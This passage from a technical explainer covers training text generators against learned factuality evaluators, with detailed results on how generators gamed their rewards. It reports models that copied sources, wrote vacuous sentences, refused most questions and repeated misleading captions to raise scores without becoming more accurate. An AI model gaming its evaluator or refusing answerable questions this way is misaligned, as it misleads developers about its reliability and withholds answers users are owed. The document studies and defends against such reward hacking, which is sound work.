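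Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, examined when a verifier chooses labels more accurately than majority voting. They defined confidence as the share of attempts that reach the majority answer. Letting the verifier choose the answer improved label accuracy by up to about five points at low confidence, but made almost no difference at medium and high confidence.

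Their method therefore treats problems differently depending on confidence:

- At 60% or above, it accepts the majority answer and uses the problem to train the verifier. Correct solutions of unusual length also earn the generator a bonus, which keeps its answers varied.
- Between 40% and 60%, it accepts the majority answer without checking.
- Below 40%, the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The method then uses the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks, or skips the problem if none does.

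The table gives average results on six tests for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| Majority vote alone | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| Confidence-based method | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Known answers | 45.6% | 70.2% |

Majority voting barely improved single-attempt accuracy and made the model much less likely to find a correct answer in 16 tries. The new method did almost as well as training on known answers, but not because of the verifier alone. On the five tests for which Li and colleagues report each component's effect, adding the verifier raised average single-attempt accuracy from 35.8% to 37.0%, and adding the length bonus as well raised it to 42.3%.

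Updating the verifier still improved results in the full system. With a frozen verifier, single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest was 9.8% instead of 18.2%, and the chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts was 28.8% instead of 47.0%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the second difference is about five problems. The frozen verifier also made more errors as training continued, while the updated one improved.

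### Why these results may not carry over to summaries

Both studies support updating an evaluator along with its generator. They are weaker evidence that self-made labels would work for open-ended text. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer that a program can compare across attempts, but an article has many good summaries, and two of them rarely use the same words.

Developers could vote on each claim separately instead, but the same unsupported claim may appear in most of the samples. The Harwick generator's most probable summary reports the sale as settled. If six of ten samples do the same, a majority vote labels the error as supported. The same could happen with the pool's opening date if the model learned it in training.

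Checking also differs, because the verifier in the confidence-based method puts a proposed answer back into the problem and looks for a contradiction, and an invented reason contradicts nothing in the Harwick article. To reject it, an evaluator has to establish that the article gives no such reason, which no calculation can do.

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar loop on science questions, for which no program can check the reasoning. Its model writes solutions and proposes checks in ordinary language, such as testing a physical property or working backwards from the answer. A fixed judge model with 235 billion parameters then applies every check to every solution.

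Training began on 4,000 questions with known answers. A check received a reward for rejecting wrong solutions, and a penalty if it also rejected a correct one. On another 30,000 questions without answers, a solution's reward was the share of checks it passed, and solutions that passed most checks were treated as correct when scoring the checks. Rewarding agreement alone would favor trivial checks that pass everything, so He and colleagues also rewarded checks for differing from one another.

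The gains were modest. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.2% on the broad MMLU-Pro test at the start, 63.3% after the labeled stage and 64.3% at the end. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of 198 science questions, its accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.7%, a gain of eight questions. Skipping the labeled stage left the model below its starting accuracy on several tests, so the system needed known answers to begin with. It also depended throughout on a judge about 30 times the size of the model being trained.

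### When self-made labels add information

Self-made labels are most useful when checking an output is easier than writing it. However confident the evaluator is, filtering raises the share of supported outputs only if the evaluator passes supported outputs more often than unsupported ones among the generator's current outputs.

The evaluator's errors also have to differ from the generator's, and several checks are useful only if their errors differ from one another. He and colleagues give a formula for the second case. If each of M checks is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two checks, then

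variance of the average verdict = ε(1 − ε)/M × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

With ε = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.46 for a single check and 0.16 for eight independent checks. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 0.34 with eight checks and 0.33 with 100. Asking one model the same question repeatedly therefore adds little once the random variation has averaged out. An evaluator from another model family, or one with evidence that the generator lacks, as in FenCE, is more likely to make different errors.

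Planted errors can add information even when neither condition holds, because their labels do not depend on the evaluator's judgment. Developers can take a summary that people have confirmed as supported and change "decide in March whether to sell the site" to "sell the site". They know that the new version is unsupported even if every available evaluator accepts it. In the example at the start of this section, adding invented reasons to supported summaries would give the evaluator the labels it lacks. But someone first has to discover that the evaluator accepts invented reasons, by comparing some accepted summaries with their sources.

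## How a generator can score higher without becoming more accurate

During training, the evaluator's score can rise without the generator becoming more reliable. One reason is that the evaluator makes errors. If it accepts "Harwick council will close the Mill Lane pool because of falling visitor numbers" when the article doesn't give that reason, the generator learns to invent reasons. The other is that the score doesn't measure whether answers are useful to readers. If the generator answers every question about the article with "Repairs to its roof would have cost £400,000", even a perfect evaluator would accept every answer, because the article supports it.

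Retraining the evaluator can fix only its errors. New labels would teach it to reject the invented reason, but they wouldn't change how it scores the sentence about the roof, because a person would also label that sentence as supported. Developers can fix an incomplete score only by changing what they reward.

Some evaluators make errors because they are sensitive to surface features. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports signs of this in automatic metrics, and tests whether their scores rise when a summary contains phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses". A generator can also exploit a score that measures only part of quality, mainly by copying the source, writing less, writing sentences that say almost nothing, or refusing to answer.

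### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the source passages, and authored otherwise. When four models answered questions from passages, the evaluator rejected authored sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the question set. This gap reflected a real difference in accuracy. In a separate collection of model outputs labeled by people, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

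Suppose the reward R is the share of an answer's sentences that the evaluator accepts. Let ρ be the share of sentences that are copied, and let s_c and s_a be the acceptance rates for copied and authored sentences. Copied sentences contribute ρ·s_c to the reward and authored ones (1 − ρ)·s_a, so

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The model Qwen3.5-9B has rates close to s_a = 0.85 and s_c = 0.96 on the question set ASQA. At these values, raising ρ from 0.39 to 0.73 increases R from 0.893 to 0.930, but the evaluator still rejects 15% of the sentences the generator writes itself.

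Copying reduces the number of unsupported sentences readers see, from 11 in 100 to about 7. But it doesn't make the generator any better at putting the source into its own words, which it must do to summarize a long document, combine several passages or explain a technical text to a layperson.

### How the shortcuts replace one another

The training experiment by Pham and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows how large this effect can be. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on R with GRPO, then tried two common defenses and two versions of DPO. The results below are for ASQA, in percentages except for length. A sentence is vacuous if the evaluator accepts it given only the question and no passages, as with "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column is the share of known short answers that the text contains.

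| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

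Without a defense, GRPO produced a generator that mostly quoted. After training, 81% of its answers contained no sentence it had written itself. Copying cannot explain the whole rise in the reward. At the original acceptance rates, the formula gives at most 0.96 even if every sentence is copied, but the reward reached 0.989. The acceptance rates must also have risen, probably because a 14-word answer can leave out whatever the evaluator is most likely to reject.

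The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. If training reached its optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β). Compare a refusal that the evaluator accepts (R = 1) with an answer with three of its four sentences accepted (R = 0.75). With β = 0.04, as used here, the odds of the refusal over the answer would rise by a factor of 518, though real training stops far short of that. Multiplying β by ten would reduce the factor to 1.9, but it would weaken the incentive for real improvements just as much.

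The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to the difference between s_c and s_a, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 12%, but the model now refused to answer almost two thirds of the questions, usually by saying that the passages did not contain the answer. The evaluator must have accepted most of these refusals, since the reward stayed at 92%.

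Some refusals of this kind are probably evaluator errors as well. Pham and colleagues also trained three other models with the copy penalty. A separate judge model rated the passages as fully or partly answering 47% of all the questions the four models refused across five question sets. When the passages do contain the answer, the statement that they don't is false, and an evaluator could learn to reject it. Retraining would not help with a refusal that contains no claim about the passages, such as "I can't answer that."

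DPO also increased copying, even when the two answers in each training pair copied almost equally. This may be because the evaluator also gives higher scores to wording that is close to the source but not copied from it. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by their similarity to the nearest passage sentence, and the evaluator accepted 75% of the least similar third and 91% of the most similar third. An answer can therefore be preferred over the other in its pair because it paraphrases the source more closely, even if it copies no more.

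Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut when trained with the same reward and no defense. It almost stopped copying and settled on sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8%, but its answers contained only 0.5% of the known short answers. Developers who checked only for copying would have missed this failure.

### Correct claims that do not answer the question

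A generator can also write many informative, correct sentences about the wrong thing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write long answers from memory. Their evaluator split each answer into claims and checked them by web search, so this is evidence about factuality rather than support from a given source. The full reward was

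R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

Here T is the number of claims, F is the number found correct, and W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. In the table, GPT-4o compares the trained model's answers with the original's, and 50% means they are equally good.

| Reward | Claims found correct | Correct claims per answer | GPT-4o preference |
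|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail as well as accuracy produced the highest scores on both factual measures but the worst answers, because the model learned to add general statements that were true but irrelevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding a relevance term to the reward fixed this, and accuracy was less than two points lower than when accuracy alone was rewarded.

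The accuracy term did not make the answers less detailed, although rewards of this type often do, perhaps partly because its formula has a 1 in the denominator. With no errors, an answer with one correct claim earns only 0.5, while one with 50 earns 0.98. The preferences come from GPT-4o rather than human raters, though GPT-4o was a different and stronger judge than the one used in training.

### Rewarding only what the generator writes itself

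Pham and colleagues propose a remedy called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which changes two parts of GRPO. The first is the reward. Each sentence receives a credit r, which is 0 if the sentence is copied or vacuous. Otherwise the credit depends on p, the evaluator's probability that the passages support the sentence:

r = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

The credit is 0 for any p up to 0.5 and rises to 1 at p = 1, so a sentence that the evaluator scores near 1 gets more credit than one it scores just above 0.5.

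The second change is to the weights in the update. Standard GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same weight, so a copied sentence benefits from the good sentences around it. When Pham and colleagues applied GRPO's weights to samples from the untrained models, many sentences had a weight of zero. Among the rest, 72% of copied sentences and 76% of supported, informative authored sentences had a positive weight. ASC instead compares each sentence with all the sentences in all the answers sampled for that question. A sentence with credit r gets the weight (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the credits of all those sentences.

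Suppose the question is "What is happening to the Mill Lane pool in Harwick?", and the generator samples two answers, with the following sentences.

| Answer | Sentence | p | Credit | GRPO weight | ASC weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool. | 0.99 | 0 (copied) | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | Mill Lane is a pool in Harwick. | 0.97 | 0 (vacuous) | +1.0 | −0.8 |
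| 2 | The council will wait until March to decide on a sale. | 0.90 | 0.85 | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| 2 | Fixing the roof was priced at £400,000. | 0.80 | 0.68 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | Visitor numbers had been falling. | 0.10 | 0 (unsupported) | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The evaluator accepts both sentences of the first answer but only two of the three in the second, so GRPO makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable. ASC raises the probability of only the two supported sentences that the generator wrote in its own words.

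The example also shows two weaknesses of ASC. The copied sentence is the only one that answers the question directly, but ASC discourages it as much as the invented claim about visitor numbers. The generator can earn credit for the same information only by rewording it. ASC also does not correct evaluator errors. If the evaluator mistakenly gave the claim about visitor numbers a probability of 0.95, that sentence would receive the highest weight.

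### What the remedy achieved

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on two question sets and tested them on those and three others, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judged the authored sentences. The table shows averages over the five question sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" is a simpler method that also scores sentences one by one, but credits any sentence the evaluator accepts.

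| Training | Authored sentences judged unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

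The copy penalty would have come out ahead on error rate alone, but it produced a model that refuses four out of five questions. In all 20 combinations, ASC lowered the error rate and increased the number of supported authored sentences (those the model wrote itself). The median fall in the error rate was 38% and the median rise in supported authored sentences was 46%, counted by a held-out MiniCheck model. Longer answers can contain more errors even at a lower error rate, so the number of unsupported authored sentences per answer also matters. It fell in 16 combinations and did not rise significantly in any.

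Both of ASC's tests for shortcuts were necessary. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose to 33%, above its level before training. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA, one of the question sets not used in training, went from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found a smaller one. For each of 250 questions, they checked one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which model had written each. They judged 83 of the original model's sentences unsupported and 62 of the trained model's. This 25% fall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but a quarter of the trained model's authored sentences still lacked support. Measured with Gemma, the fall was 38% for the same model and question set.

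There is less evidence that readers prefer the new answers. In 75 comparisons, the annotators chose ASC's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, with 41 ties. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Two judge models rated the answers about equal. ASC therefore seems to have improved support without making the answers worse. According to the same judges, none of the other methods did this.

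Each of the other methods had only one training run per model, and nobody has yet tested ASC on models larger than 9 billion parameters. The copy test also detects only matching runs of words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The trained models made little use of this gap, writing fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations.

#### Refusing when the source has no answer

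ASC gives no credit for a justified refusal, and the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused. On 181 such questions, the judge usually preferred the refusal, giving ASC a win rate of 32%. For a system that answers medical or legal questions, this loss of justified refusals could matter more than the gains elsewhere.

Developers can reward refusals directly, but then they have to stop the generator from refusing too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for information. The basic reward for refusing a question is 1 − p*, where p* is the model's estimated ability to answer it. If p* is 0.1, for example, the reward is 0.9. The method lowers this reward, down to −1 in extreme cases, when the model refuses more often in a training batch than these estimates predict, and raises it when the model refuses less often.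 *KARL* (2026) notes that earlier methods with explicit rewards for refusing reduced hallucination, but that their models still refused too much and became less accurate overall.

### When readers want quotations

Copying can also be useful. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) starts from the same observation as Pham and colleagues, that responses which copy more contain fewer hallucinations, and trains a model to include fragments of the source in its answers. With only 365 training examples, the model's accuracy on FaithEval, a test of whether answers follow the given text, was 12.2% to 24.5% higher than that of the best alternative. Accuracy is a more convincing measure here than the share of supported sentences, because copying irrelevant sentences would not raise accuracy.

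Quotations are also easier to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people rate answers that ranged from lists of source excerpts to free rewriting with citations. People took over 40% longer to verify a cited sentence when quotations were paraphrased. The freest answers took up to three times as long to verify as quotations, and citations properly supported far fewer of their sentences.

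People nevertheless found reworded answers more useful than quoted ones, by as much as 200% between the two extremes, because quoted answers could give the facts without the conclusion. About half of the less useful quoted answers to questions that require several steps did this. One such question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave each director's nationality but never stated that they differed.

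Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations when the stakes are high and the source is already in a suitable form, for example when lawyers search legal documents or doctors read patient histories. Simplifying a medical record for the patient requires paraphrasing, so the generator has to paraphrase reliably. The systems they tested are from 2024, and current models may lose less accuracy when they paraphrase.

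Even a system that is meant to quote needs a reward for choosing passages that answer the question. Pham and colleagues suggest that the ordinary reward is enough for tasks that call for quotation, though their own results make this doubtful. Plain GRPO produced a generator that quoted, but its answers were 14 words long and contained far fewer of the known answers.

### Consistent reasoning copied from a caption

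A reward for consistency caused a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the reasoning and the final answer, not support from a source. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose during training, but the reasoning and answers increasingly disagreed.

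They then gave the main reward only if the answer was correct and a second model judged the reasoning consistent with it. By itself, this change kept reasoning and answers aligned. The collapse happened when they combined it with training data meant to teach the model to resist misleading text. They added either a caption or the opening of a line of reasoning to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Half of these additions were correct and half were wrong.

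Training became unstable, and the model learned to repeat whatever text it received. In one test, a photograph showed carrot sticks, but the caption called them celery sticks. The model repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". A model trained on the same data without the consistency reward described the picture instead of repeating the caption, and answered correctly.

The second model's verdict on the celery answer would have been right, because the reasoning and the answer agree, but the score didn't measure whether the reasoning came from the picture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct captions made copying the easiest way to earn the full reward. Wrong captions should have discouraged copying, since a copied error earns no reward for the answer. But if the model failed on nearly all of its attempts at those questions, the attempts would have had almost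 equal scores, and equal scores give GRPO no training signal. This explanation is untested. The evidence that copying caused the collapse is also thin. It consists mainly of a few early training runs and two published examples, and results varied widely between random seeds.

### The same pressures in reranking

Reranking can favor some of the same behavior without any training. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from the untrained models and picked the one with the highest reward. The picked answers contained more copying than average for every model and question set they examined. The effect is weaker than in training because reranking can only choose among answers the generator already writes, and its choice doesn't affect how the generator answers the next question.

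Selection also favors short answers. Even if the average share of supported sentences doesn't depend on length, a short answer is more likely to get a perfect score because it has fewer sentences that could fail. Refusals benefit in the same way. If 6% of a generator's answers are refusals, and they occur independently of the question, eight samples will include at least one about 39% of the time. In practice the figure is lower because refusals cluster on certain questions. Any refusal that the evaluator accepts ties for the top score. Developers can reduce both effects by breaking ties in favor of the answer with more supported claims.

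The tendency to copy comes from the evaluator, not from reranking itself. Ravaut and colleagues trained a reranker to predict ROUGE scores, and the summaries it chose for CNN/DM articles copied less than the summarizer's own top choices. Human-written references in that collection contain less copied text than machine summaries do, so training a reranker to match them should favor rewording.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, designed a selection rule to counteract copying. They divided a summarizer's training data into four groups by how much the reference summaries copied, and trained one model on each. The models produced candidate summaries with different amounts of copying, and a selector chose the one that copied least among those a consistency classifier accepted.

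The same four models also served as a control for how faithful a summarizer becomes just by copying more. The table compares several systems on Gigaword, a collection of news headlines. Raters judged summaries of 200 articles. For each system, the control column estimates the rating of a summarizer that copies the same amount, using linear interpolation between the two nearest control models.

| System | Words found in the source | Rated faithful | Control with equal copying |
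|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Dropping training examples the model finds hard to predict | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The two methods designed to improve faithfulness raised it by three to four points, but neither did better than the control, so their whole gain could have come from copying more. The selector scored 2.5 points above its control, though with 200 articles that difference could be chance. It also beat the control on a collection of how-to articles. The clearer result is that the selector copied much less than the model with ordinary training and was rated about equally faithful.

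This type of selector needs an accurate classifier because it prefers the candidates that copy least, which are therefore the most likely to contain an error. Ladhak and colleagues had to train their classifier further on human labels from the same collections before it worked. When they replaced the classifier with human judgments, 98% of the selected Gigaword headlines were faithful, and these headlines copied slightly less than those selected with the classifier. So a faithful, well-reworded candidate was nearly always available, but the classifier often failed to identify it.

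## Checking whether hallucination fell

To tell whether a rising score reflects more reliable writing, developers need measurements that are not used in selection or training. They should choose these measurements before the first round, because afterwards they may be tempted to report whichever one improved.

### A test plan

1. Set aside several hundred test sources of the kind the system will handle, and never use them for training or for choosing settings. Keep a second set untouched until the end. Pham and colleagues added the question set ExpertQA only after every training run had finished, so they could not have tuned anything to it.
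2. Before training and after every round, generate one output for each test source with the same prompt and decoding settings. Save some outputs from within each round too. In the copying experiment, GRPO had already shortened the answers a quarter of the way through training.
3. Score the outputs with the training evaluator and with a held-out evaluator from a different model family. Check the held-out evaluator against human labels first. Pham and colleagues set their judge's threshold on half of a human-labeled collection and tested it on the other half. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 75% for the checker that supplied the reward.
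4. Have people label a random sample of each round's outputs against the sources. Mix the rounds together, and hide the round and the scores. Repeat some old outputs to see whether the labelers' standards have drifted.
5. Measure length, copying, refusals and coverage on all outputs.
6. Repeat the training with other random seeds if possible. Three ASC runs that differed only in their seed gave a 4-billion-parameter model error rates of 6.5%, 7.9% and 8.6% on ExpertQA, compared with 8.7% before training. More labels from one run would not reveal this variation.

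The measures in step 5 can be simple:

| Measure | Definition | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words and claims per output | Words fall below 85% of the original |
| Copying | Share of words in runs of five or more that also appear in the source | It rises by more than 3 points |
| Refusals | Share of outputs in which every sentence declines to answer | They rise by more than 3 points |
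| Coverage | Share of the source's key facts that the output states correctly | It falls by more than a margin set in advance |

The first three measures use the same limits as Pham and colleagues, and these limits are somewhat arbitrary. Of 60 results for the methods that Pham and colleagues compared with ASC, 55 counted as shortcuts with a margin of 3 points and 29 with a margin of 10.

Shorter outputs are more likely to be fully consistent. If 95% of a generator's claims are supported and its errors are independent, 77% of its five-claim summaries are fully consistent, compared with 90% of its two-claim summaries. A generator could therefore raise its share of fully consistent summaries by 13 points by writing shorter ones. Developers should report the share of supported claims as well as the share of consistent outputs.

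To measure coverage, people list each source's key facts before seeing any outputs. For the Harwick article, these could be the vote to close the pool, the cost of repairs and the decision due in March. Candidate B covers one of the three and candidate D covers two. Pham and colleagues measured how much of a reference answer each output covered. On average, training with the copy penalty raised the reward from 83.5% to 90.2%, but coverage fell from 45.0% to 31.4%.

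### Correcting the pass rate for evaluator errors

If c is the share of outputs that are consistent, the true- and false-accept rates from the selection formula (TPR and FPR) give

pass rate = c·TPR + (1 − c)·FPR

Solving for c gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

c = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose TPR is 0.90, FPR is 0.20, and the pass rate rises from 0.69 to 0.83 over several rounds.

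| | Pass rate | FPR | Implied consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.20 | 70% |
| After, with the old error rates | 0.83 | 0.20 | 90% |
| After, if FPR has risen to 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 70% |

With the old error rates, the correction turns a 14-point rise in the pass rate into a 20-point rise in consistency. But if the false-accept rate has risen to 0.67, consistency has not improved. Developers therefore have to remeasure the error rates on new outputs in each round.

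Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction partly because it remains valid when the share of correct outputs changes. But they assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, and training against the evaluator can easily change them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies heavily on the same assumption, even without training. It applies error rates from 164 labeled pairs to 65,704 pairs, including a type absent from the labeled set, and calls the transfer "a plausible but untested assumption".

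Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. Two judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the apparent gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The generators before and after training are also different models, so reusing old error rates can cause the same kind of mistake.

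Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR separately for each model. In the worked example, this difference falls from 0.70 to 0.23. The correction divides by it, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.4 points before training and 4.3 points after. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that TPR is higher than FPR.

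#### Using the new labels directly

Once people have labeled a random sample of new outputs, developers no longer need the correction to estimate consistency. They can simply count the consistent outputs. Suppose people label 200 outputs per round, and the evaluator scores so many others that chance variation in the pass rate is negligible. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, the approximate 95% margins of error are:

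| Estimate | When 70% are consistent | When 90% are consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±4.2 points |
| Corrected pass rate | ±6.6 points | ±6.2 points |
| Labels and pass rate combined | ±4.6 points | ±3.5 points |

The corrected estimate is less precise than one made directly from the human labels, because the correction uses those labels only to estimate the error rates. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. No judge was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

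The combined estimate comes from a method called prediction-powered inference:

c = consistent share of the labeled outputs + λ × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate on the labeled outputs)

Suppose people find 86% of the labeled outputs consistent. The evaluator passes 80% of those but 83% of all outputs, so the labeled sample was probably slightly worse than average. With λ = 0.45, which is close to the best value for these error rates when 90% of outputs are consistent, the estimate rises from 86% to 87.3%. This method was the most reliable one Fiedler tested, although most of its intervals in biology still missed the true difference.

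The labels matter most when the evaluator passes nearly everything, because either few errors remain or the evaluator is missing them. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge's report of no failures puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent human data.

### Why a held-out evaluator can be wrong in the same way

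A held-out evaluator reveals overfitting only if its errors differ from those of the training evaluator. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) explains why the errors may not differ. It studies metrics that, like consistency evaluators, score an output using its source and no human-written reference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth used these metrics to choose outputs in order to expose the metrics' limits, rather than to improve the text.

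For translation, they reranked a strong system's beams with COMET-QE, a metric trained on human ratings. On German to English, the average score reached 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 competition. They also used beam search to find the translations that scored highest on a second metric, Prism-src. In one German sentence, a man has a bad hangover, or "Kater", which also means tomcat. The translation found by the search rendered the hangover as "one powerful cat". This translation scored −0.4, well above the correct human translation at −1.6. For summarization, they picked the source sentences that most increased the QuestEval score.

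All three methods scored highest on the metrics they optimized, but their outputs often scored average or worse on metrics that use human references. No people rated the outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how bad they were.

For held-out evaluators, the more important result is that the metrics tend to favor systems whose outputs resemble what the metrics' underlying models would write, even when those systems had not optimized the metrics. Deutsch and colleagues used the outputs each metric scored highest as references and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled them. This similarity correlated at 0.95 with the Prism-src score, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. Two evaluators built from similar models or data could therefore both give a generator higher scores for moving towards the kind of output they both favor. The practical harm is less certain, since an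 earlier study found no evidence that this kind of bias distorted Prism-src's ranking of systems.

Deutsch and colleagues advise using reference-free metrics to diagnose a system's behavior, not to measure progress. They accept that consistency with a source must be judged without a reference, so here their advice amounts to checking the metric against human judgments. It also helps if the held-out evaluator differs from the training evaluator in training data and method as well as model family.

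Even an evaluator with no errors in common can give a high score to a useless generator. When GRPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B to sentences like "A film was made.", a held-out checker rated 99.8% of the model's own sentences as supported, up from 83.0%. The checker was probably right about nearly all of them. Detecting such cases requires measures of coverage and human judgments, which also revealed the weakness of the guided summaries in the SelfGAN experiment.

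### How many human judgments a five-point change needs

The most efficient comparison uses the same test sources before and after training. People label both outputs for each source. Suppose 600 sources give these results:

| | Consistent after | Inconsistent after |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent before** | 420 | 45 |
| **Inconsistent before** | 75 | 60 |

The number of consistent outputs rose from 465 to 495 out of 600, or from 77.5% to 82.5%. The gain of 30 is the 75 outputs that improved minus the 45 that got worse. The other 480 pairs add the same amount to both totals, so they are no evidence of which generator is better. They do affect the size of the gain in percentage terms, since the same 30 outputs would be 15 points if there were only 200 pairs.

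The sign test used earlier for reranking gives a probability of about 0.8% that chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 75 to 45. Treating the two rounds as unrelated samples would give about 3%, because it ignores that some sources are hard for both generators.

If d is the share of pairs whose verdict changes and δ is the difference to detect, the number of pairs needed is about

n = (1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²))² / δ²

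This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. For a five-point improvement:

| Verdict changes | Improved | Got worse | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 625 |
| 30% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 940 |

Without pairing, detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 sources per round. With pairing, 625 sources still require 1,250 labels for the first comparison, or 3,750 judgments if three people label each output. Later rounds can reuse the old labels. If a generator writes identical summaries in both rounds, the pair cannot affect the difference, so it needs no labels for this comparison.

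Careless labeling increases the number of pairs needed because it creates false changes. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, about 10% of the pairs with no real change will appear to have changed. In the first row of the table, this would raise the requirement from 310 pairs to about 680.

Ties make preference tests less informative in the same way. If the 22-to-12 split and the share of ties that Pham and colleagues found are typical, a test would need about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference for ASC, instead of the 75 it would need without ties.

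### Looking for shortcuts directly

Developers can also look for specific ways a model might exploit its evaluator. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) did this in *MedAgent-R1* for a 7-billion-parameter model that searches medical sources, lists its evidence with citations and answers a question. During reinforcement learning, the model received credit for a correct answer only if an NLI classifier judged that the passages it cited entailed every claim in its evidence.

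GPT-5.5, which had no part in training, judged whether the citations supported the claims. Before reinforcement learning, 16.5% of claims were unsupported. That share rose to 31.8% when only correct answers earned a reward, but fell to 4.7% with the full reward. Chen and colleagues then checked for three ways the model could have scored well on the classifier without using the evidence properly.

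| Possible shortcut | Check | Full reward | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
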